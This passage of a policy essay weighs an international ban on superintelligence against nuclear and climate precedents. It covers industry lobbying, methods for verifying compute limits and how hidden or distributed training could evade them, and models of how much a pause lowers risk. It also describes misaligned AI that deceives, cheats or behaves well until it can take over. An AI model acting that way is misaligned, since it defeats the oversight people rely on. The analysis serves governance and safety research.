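Nothing obvious could replace the advantage over rivals that governments hope to gain from advanced AI, whereas solar power can replace the electricity a country gets from coal. Governments want to be ahead of their rivals, or at least not behind, and a country that settles for specialized AI while its rival builds superintelligence will be behind. The only replacement is an assurance that the rival has stopped too, and providing it depends on being able to distinguish civil uses of AI from forbidden ones.

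### Who would pay to stop a ban?

Weapons contractors in the 1980s had one main customer, the government, and could hope to sell it conventional weapons if it bought fewer nuclear ones. They protected themselves mostly by spreading work across the country. Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber, had subcontractors in 48 states, so almost every senator had jobs to defend. Jobs were only one reason Congress kept paying for new weapons, but members could support the freeze without threatening those jobs. The House passed its freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, and twenty days later voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile.

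Oil companies sell to the public and have campaigned to protect those sales. In 2018, a campaign led by oil companies spent more than $30 million opposing a proposed carbon fee in Washington State, and voters rejected the fee. The advocacy group Climate Power counted $445 million in donations, lobbying and advertising by the oil and gas industry in the 2024 US election cycle.

The AI industry built a comparable operation within about a year. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms by the end of 2025. Meta set aside another $65 million for state races. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. Since the fund opposed the sponsor of such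 a mild law, it would presumably fight a ban much harder. Its method resembles that of the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 warned other candidates by spending heavily against a few.

Some of the AI industry's money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that another group, Guardrails Action, warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. Oil companies and weapons contractors seldom financed their critics as Anthropic has. But no large AI company pays for a campaign to ban superintelligence.

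Investors also support the industry. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the whole company was valued at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That is more than 18 times its annualized revenue, so buyers were paying mainly for future growth. A ban on superintelligence would take nothing from Anthropic's present customers, but it could cut the share price as soon as it seemed likely to pass. Shareholders could therefore lose money immediately, while the public would only forgo a future benefit. Some of those shareholders are ordinary savers, since Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on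 Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

AI may already rival oil in how much investors stand to lose. Semieniuk and colleagues calculated in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022) that plausible climate policies would destroy more than $1 trillion in expected oil and gas profits. A ban on advanced AI would not wipe out all of Anthropic's value. But seven companies tied to the data center boom have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT launched, and Furman attributes about two fifths of the rise in US share values to them.

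Lenders could also lose money under a ban. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects capital spending by five large technology companies to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to surpass the cash from their operations for the first time. The companies are turning to leases, private loans and other debt, which spread the risk to banks and funds. Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, so the longer a campaign takes, the more people will have money at stake. The damage to the wider economy might be smaller than those sums suggest. In Furman's simulation, an end to the data center boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would lower US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession.

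Even an AI company that favors caution depends on recursive self-improvement, which many campaigners want to stop above all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around achieving it, with a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. That judgment was somewhat too harsh, since Anthropic delayed its next model on its own a month later, but a delay of weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the plan.

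Opponents of a ban can also appeal to rivalry with China. Weapons contractors had a similar argument about the Soviet Union but lacked a mass market. Oil companies had a mass market and argued that domestic drilling made the country safer, but few people thought that a country that gave up coal would be at its rival's mercy. The AI industry has both the customers and the security argument. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) ranks transformative AI as harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index of five conditions such as the reward for defecting and the difficulty of enforcement. The scores are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. The reward for defecting also depends on a belief that superintelligence would obey whoever built it. A government that expected to lose control of it would have no reason to want it first, and China's progress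 would be a reason to negotiate a ban rather than oppose one.

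## Could a ban be verified when the same chips and models serve ordinary business?

A government that fears its rival's superintelligence program will want proof that the rival has stopped before it ends its own. Nuclear arms control has more than fifty years of experience with this kind of verification, and climate agreements use a looser form. In both fields, forbidden activity leaves traces that outsiders can measure. Training a large AI model leaves traces too, because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. But a chatbot with millions of customers runs on the same kind of chips, so inspectors enforcing a ban that leaves existing products on sale would have to distinguish training a model from serving customers.

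### How governments check the older agreements

Nuclear tests are hard to hide because they shake the ground. Seismologists can usually tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by its waves, because an explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of about 300 sensor stations that monitor for tests, partly by sampling the air for radioactive particles. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was weaker than a thousand tons of TNT, but stations as far away as South America recorded it.

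Satellites made the first limits on long-range missiles possible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit launchers, such as silos, instead of missiles, because a satellite could photograph a silo under construction but could not count the missiles stored in a factory. Later treaties added inspectors, who sometimes needed instruments. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

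Checking a civilian nuclear program is more like auditing a warehouse. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) start with the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they can weigh and sample. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

According to Baker, the strongest version of each of these systems has had no known major failure, although few countries are known to have tried to cheat under them. Weaker versions did fail. The IAEA's older inspections focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and governments then gave the agency more power to look elsewhere.

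Climate agreements depend mainly on self-reporting. Each country estimates its emissions by multiplying the fuel it burned by the carbon in that fuel, does similar calculations for cement, cattle and forests, and has outside experts review the method. The errors can be large. In 2015 China raised its official figures for coal use in past years by up to 17 percent. Satellites now detect some emissions that these estimates miss, especially methane leaking from oil and gas fields. In 2022 the International Energy Agency estimated that the energy industry's methane emissions were about 70 percent higher than governments had reported.

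Climate agreements can survive such errors because no country gains a decisive advantage from a few unreported coal plants. Slow detection may also be good enough when the harm builds slowly. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that someone had apparently been making a banned CFC since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The violation probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but it went on for years, and an AI laboratory can train several generations of models in that time.

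### Was the nuclear freeze verifiable?

Reagan told a meeting of evangelical Christians in March 1983 that the proposed nuclear freeze would be "virtually impossible to verify." Critics worried most about production, because satellites could count silos but could not see inside factories. Cruise missiles were small enough to hide in a truck, and a nuclear-armed missile could look the same as a conventional one.

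Randall Forsberg argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a treaty that set limits. To enforce a limit of 500 missiles, inspectors have to find and count them all, whereas under a halt a single new missile proves a violation. Other supporters of a halt, including the former CIA director William Colby, said the United States would notice any cheating large enough to matter. Each side already had many thousands of warheads, so a few dozen secret ones would have changed little. Moscow also proved willing to accept some foreign monitoring. In 1986, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

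The 1987 treaty confirmed Forsberg's reasoning about complete bans. It eliminated a class of missiles, so any such missile seen anywhere after the deadline would have been a violation. But it did not show that inspectors could have verified the entire freeze, because it let both countries keep the warheads from the destroyed missiles and did not stop them from making more warheads.

Neither of the freeze advocates' main arguments carries over easily to AI. A ban on all AI chips would be easy to check, for the reason Forsberg gave, but hardly any campaigner wants one. Most want existing models to keep running, so a working chip would not prove a violation. Colby's argument depended on the size of the existing nuclear arsenals. With AI, a small violation could matter as much as a large one if a single secret project could build a superintelligence.

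### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers a general theory of why some weapons are much harder to control than others. Almost all military technology is dual use, meaning that it has both harmless and dangerous uses, so the theory focuses on two narrower properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the civilian use from the military one, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when the two uses look alike, and when the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Governments can usually cope with one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

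They tested the theory on 24 military technologies. Long-range rockets moved from the harder category to the easier one. The Soviet Union refused the American freeze offer of 1964 partly because the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space centers, since the Soviets used the same boosters for missiles and space launches. By the early 1970s the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. The United States could then tell them apart from above, so it dropped its demand for inspections.

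By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but satellites by then had so many other military and commercial uses that the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

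Of the five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because Vaynman and Volpe did the sorting themselves, the most favorable category contains just two cases, and relations between the superpowers also affected which talks succeeded. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone and suggest that governments regulate what states do with it instead of what they possess. A ban on superintelligence would draw a different line, between training a forbidden model and ordinary AI work, both of which may be civilian. The theory still applies, because inspectors would have to tell the two apart without learning too much about everything else on the chips.

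The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, which makes their purpose hard to judge from outside, but an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. Nobody can make a bomb from 5 percent uranium without enriching it further, though enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes more than half the work of enriching it to bomb grade. Nuclear technology also has few uses, so governments can let inspectors into a reactor without exposing the rest of their economy or armed forces.

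Coal plants are easier to check than uranium. Campaigners object to their ordinary use, so an inspector only has to check whether a plant is running, and satellites can often detect its heat and steam. Coal is used across much of the economy, but a country reveals little of military value by letting others monitor its power plants. Climate negotiators can find coal plants easily but have had great trouble persuading governments to close them.

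AI chips pose the same difficulties as satellites. A large data center is easy to see, but its chips can train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Training used to be easy to recognize because thousands of chips worked in step for weeks, while customers' demand rose and fell with the time of day. Newer methods train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers, which looks more like serving customers. The same machines may also hold the data of banks, hospitals and armies. Inspectors also have no equivalent of the uranium sample. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while methods for examining the inside of an AI model have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

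Engineers might be able to make permitted and forbidden uses easier to tell apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends early work on chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart because they had different jobs. AI companies have less reason to want separate chips, since a chip that can both train and run models is more useful to them, so governments would probably have to require the separation.

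### Can chips play the part of uranium?

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons for thinking that nuclear controls will not work for AI:

- AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear technology is important mainly for weapons and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. AI has no ingredient that is as easy to control.
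- A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how others treat it. AI's strategic value rises gradually as it improves.

The weakest of these objections to a ban on superintelligence is that AI delivers its value gradually. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make it more like the bomb, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. AI's wide usefulness makes inspections more intrusive and expensive. The most serious problem would be the lack of a controllable ingredient like uranium, because inspectors would have nothing to count.

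Advanced chips are the nearest candidate for controls like those on nuclear technology. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Horowitz and Kahn object that smugglers have already taken many restricted chips to China, that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Evidence of smuggling has since grown, and American prosecutors have charged several people with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. But people have evaded nuclear controls too. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and governments kept the controls and tightened them.

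Baker had already argued for optimism in 2023, though he considered only rules for training models on industrial numbers of specialized chips. He concluded that checking compliance with such rules need not be harder than anything nuclear inspectors had managed, if governments prepared. Companies would object to revealing where their data centers are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than that of nuclear inspections.

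Baker's preparations are demanding. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect a chip's work without exposing its owner's data. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early and expand it later, as the superpowers did when they let inspectors check intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. His conclusion holds only while dangerous training needs thousands of specialized chips. Baker therefore disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn less than he seems to. He describes what governments could verify if they acted while chips were still scarce and necessary, and Horowitz and Kahn predict that chips will not stay scarce or necessary.

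### Registers, inspections, declared runs and embedded evaluators

Most plans for verifying an AI agreement begin with a register of chips. Each advanced chip would get an identity at the factory, and its owners would report where it went. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a register with identity checks on buyers of computing power and changes to the chips themselves. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license, or it might block training beyond a set amount. The paper, co-written by PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, calls the system a "Pause Button" but acknowledges that some parts, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

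A register works well for chips not yet made but less well for those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many ordinary businesses, and their owners are not necessarily hiding anything, but a government that distrusts its rival would want to know who has them.

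The next step is to visit the data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use now because they need no new technology, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also have to know where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit) by their large cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Even a facility several times the 10,000-H100 size might escape notice if a government set out to hide it.

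At a known data center, inspectors could check the company's account of what its chips have done. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The company would declare each training run and save copies of the model at intervals. An inspector would pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, and a company that had invented its records would risk being caught whichever stretch the inspector picked.

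A company could still leave a run out of its declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes catching such omissions by recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. If asked later, the company would have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. Inspectors would not need to trust the company's chips or read its data as it went by. But the method covers only data centers where inspectors have installed their equipment.

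Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a similar arrangement could help verify an international agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies. They could question employees, enter data centers, read internal messages, code and experiment logs, and use AI to search these records. Because inspectors would see what researchers were trying to do, they could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

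The United States already has a precedent for on-site inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the government that licenses the plants, whereas whole-lab inspection would give a rival power's staff access to some of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world. The paper answers that spies can steal those secrets anyway. This may be true, but few governments would hand over a secret because someone might steal it. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, judges that China cannot accept rules giving outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that the United States currently prefers to shield its industry from regulation.

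Evaluators who answer to an American regulator or charity would be easier for American companies to accept, but they would not reassure Beijing. Fortune (2026) reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Auditors cannot yet provide such assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of scrutiny, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. It describes the highest level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible," and finds that even the best outside assessments today make too little use of companies' private information.

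### A draft treaty and its arithmetic

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition, run it through an executive council and press other countries to join. The treaty limits training by the total number of operations a run uses:

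- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the coalition has to approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model at all.

Under the treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but not ordinary computers. Existing models could stay in use, even if their training took more operations than the treaty would allow. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the limit.

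The two limits are related because the number of chips determines how long 10^24 operations take. At its peak an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice it might reach 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, and 10^24 operations would take about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would need.

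| Size of training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 operations, where the ban begins | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4 | 99 years | 19 months | 6 days |

A group that stayed within the 16-chip rule would therefore need five years to reach the banned level, but a data center with 100,000 chips could reach it in an afternoon. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if bomb-ready material goes missing. An AI inspector who visited a large data center once a month would usually arrive after a banned run had finished, so the treaty would at first give inspectors permanent access to the chips. Companies already sell models that took far more training than the threshold allows, however, so crossing it does not necessarily mean building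 something dangerous.

Satellites alone could not enforce the treaty's 16-chip rule. The smallest facility they can reliably find has about 10,000 chips, some 600 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore also use sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. These methods might work well against a company, whose employees can go to the authorities, but they would be less reliable against a secret government project that chose its staff for loyalty.

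Other proposals set the limit higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25 operations, while two other proposals, one of them Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would allow up to 10^27, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. A higher limit is easier to verify, because a violation takes more chips and more time, but it allows more powerful models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

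### What counting chips would miss

Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take one twenty-seventh as many in three years, and 16 chips could train it in about ten weeks instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the required operations by a factor of seven on its own.

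For this reason the draft treaty would also forbid research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Checking such a ban is much harder than counting chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of computers that small. Bigger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers often need them, because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one.

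Inspectors might have more success monitoring people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. He lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, including interviews, code reviews, search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. He reasons that most people obey the law and that investors would leave.

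This approach would demand more of a free society than nuclear inspections did. The freeze would have closed weapons factories, but it would not have required the government to monitor the work of thousands of civilian programmers. Watching researchers may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. Software can run in many places at once, and it lacks the conscience that leads some people to report their employers. However, governments could monitor software closely without violating anyone's privacy.

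Finished models also make a ban hard to verify, because a model's weights are a file that people can copy. Inspectors can watch a government cut up a missile and know that it has one fewer missile, but they cannot be sure that someone who deletes a file has no other copy. Anyone who steals a model skips the training that the treaty's thresholds are meant to detect. The problem is worse for models that companies have published for download, because no treaty can recall them.

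Developers are also learning to spread training across many smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of checks, some of which use AI chips and some of which do not. It warns that if networks of thousands of consumer devices could train a forbidden model, the chip-based checks would no longer be enough. The other layers would still work, but catching a violation would depend much more on intelligence work and tips from insiders.

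Researchers still disagree about how much of this can be solved. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, if they had the political will and some cooperation from the countries they were checking. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the plans for watching known chips and tracking new ones remain fairly workable as the limit on computing falls, but finding hidden chips becomes impossible first. Their estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, or what governments should do after catching a violator.

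Negotiators could settle some of this before either government agrees to a ban. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures for automated AI research. Scientists took a similar step in 1986, when they put seismometers in Kazakhstan before either superpower had agreed to stop nuclear testing permanently. They could start with a few instruments because the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion was already well understood. Scientists working on AI verification would first have to agree on how to recognize a forbidden training run.

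## Is a partial or temporary ban worth having?

Campaigns for a total ban usually win only part of what they ask for. For climate campaigners, a partial cut in emissions is always worth something, because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so a campaign that cut emissions by a tenth for ten years would prevent about 0.02 °C of warming. That gain is small, but it does not depend on anyone cutting the other nine tenths. Some damage, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, may begin at a threshold, but nobody knows exactly where it lies, so each tonne avoided still lowers the chance of crossing it.

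Partial success also helped in arms control, though less evenly. The test ban treaty of 1963 let the superpowers keep testing underground, but it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. The 1987 treaty covered only a small part of the two arsenals, but it eliminated American missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Slower missiles give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge whether a satellite warning of five American missiles was real, and he correctly decided that it was not. Other nuclear risks depend little on the number of warheads, since either superpower could have lost half of its warheads in 1986 and still destroyed the other.

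For AI, the value of a partial or temporary ban depends on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a problem known as alignment.

### Two models of what a delay buys

Two simple models with invented numbers show how much this matters. Both start with a 40 percent chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe if companies build it at full speed. In the gradual model, each year of delay lets researchers halve the remaining risk. In the threshold model, alignment takes ten years of work, and the risk stays at 40 percent until the work is done.

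| Delay | Risk in the gradual model | Risk in the threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 1 year | 20% | 40% |
| 2 years | 10% | 40% |
| 5 years | about 1% | 40% |
| 10 years | close to zero | close to zero |

A two-year pause removes three quarters of the risk in the gradual model and none of it in the threshold model. Hardly anyone can be certain which model is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty favors the pause. Someone who thinks the models equally likely should expect it to lower the risk from 40 to 25 percent. A short delay has some value even in the threshold model if nobody knows where the threshold is, as with the ice sheets. If alignment is equally likely to take any length of time up to twenty years, two years would be enough one time in ten, and the average risk would fall from 40 to 36 percent.

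A compromise can still be a mistake if it makes a stronger ban less likely. Suppose, again with invented odds, that a campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning a ten-year ban if it holds out. If it accepts a guaranteed two-year pause instead, its chance of winning the longer ban drops to 5 percent. Accepting the pause raises the expected risk from 36 to 38 percent in the threshold model, but lowers it to about 10 percent in the gradual model. On these odds, holding out makes sense only if the campaigner is at least about 93 percent sure that the threshold model is right.

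Delay alone does not make advanced AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes the risk of running an advanced model, which builds up every month, from the further risk that comes with each step up to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it slightly increases the total risk unless safety researchers use the time to learn something that protects later models.

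Gan takes the starting numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if AI development goes at full speed and about 40 percent under strict regulation. If the regulation works like a one-year pause, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger to lower the risk that much. By the same formula, research half as productive would leave the risk at about 57 percent, and useless research would leave it at about 76 percent. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and governments have to write their rules before anyone knows.

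A regulator might want to guarantee that the monthly danger stays below a set limit and that the delay lasts no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan calculates that no rule could meet both limits if research were less than about three fifths as productive as in the example. One plan meets them at 69 percent of the example's productivity and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. A laboratory following this plan would spend a year on safety research alone, then develop AI at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. It would serve no customers for two and a half years.

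### A year or two, a decade, or a full stop

Amodei's reasoning is similar to the gradual model. He thinks that if researchers got an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, that could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong." He argues that current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and test remedies. In his second essay, he says he believes developers and governments can make the risks "very small" by making the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

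Better experimental subjects are a good reason to expect faster progress in alignment, but we can't infer from them how much work is left. The measures on offer would also delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Lifland estimates that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. Its six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this estimate is a little low. Häggström calculates more crudely that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. In the invented gradual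 model, a four-month delay would lower the risk from 40 to about 32 percent.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years. They do not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is far shorter than the delay they want, so they conclude the delay requires a deal with China. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which such a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

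Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes Lifland's estimates of how several American policies would turn out if the government tried them from early 2029. "Takeoff" here means the time between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that could take over.

| Policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
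| The leading laboratory spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation buys more time | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| The United States sabotages China's program | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A verified slowdown agreed with China | about 6 years | 28% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but his estimate of the risk falls at every step, so he does not think short delays are worthless. The drop from 75 to 60 percent comes with only about five more weeks, so he must expect most of that gain to come from how the laboratory uses its time. The main difficulty is getting the deal. According to Hamamoto, the five authors who gave odds gave their recommended plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

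Some of the same group have therefore proposed a smaller first step. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting each company to using 15 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, with independent auditors to check. In their example, a company now uses 64 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay self-accelerating AI progress by a year. They expect that year to be too short to prevent a takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system.

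Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a full stop in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Researchers at the institute drafted the treaty that would ban large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it part by part, nobody can choose its goals precisely or determine them afterward. They also argue that researchers can test their methods only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, and that if those methods fail on the first AI strong enough to do so, there will be no second attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. If they are right, two more years would not make anyone ready. Lifland would resume development if China refused a deal, but Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing to gain from that, because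 they expect the same outcome whoever builds superintelligence first.

Even if the first decisive attempt has to succeed, researchers can learn from earlier failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a more capable system might behave well until misbehaving could succeed, so a method that passed every earlier test could still fail. Neither side can settle this with existing models. But a full stop is the hardest form of ban to win, and anyone who thinks alignment needs decades should still welcome a pause that governments might extend.

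### When a short ban could make things worse

A company that stops alone may hand its lead to a less careful one. This worry was central to a dispute that began in autumn 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness." As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause. But he objects to campaigners who focus mainly on getting individual companies and employees to quit. He wants to keep open the option of careful companies building powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then using the lead to make it safe before releasing it.

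Roger Dearnaley illustrated the argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when the careful company leads and only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet, because the risk would rise from 20 to 40 percent. Whether the delay makes up for this depends on how far behind the rival is. In the gradual model, the risk would fall to about 28 percent if the rival took six months to catch up, back to 20 percent if it took a year, and to 10 percent if it took two years. This assumes that safety research continues during the delay and that the rival uses the results. In the threshold model, the risk would stay at 40 percent in all three cases.

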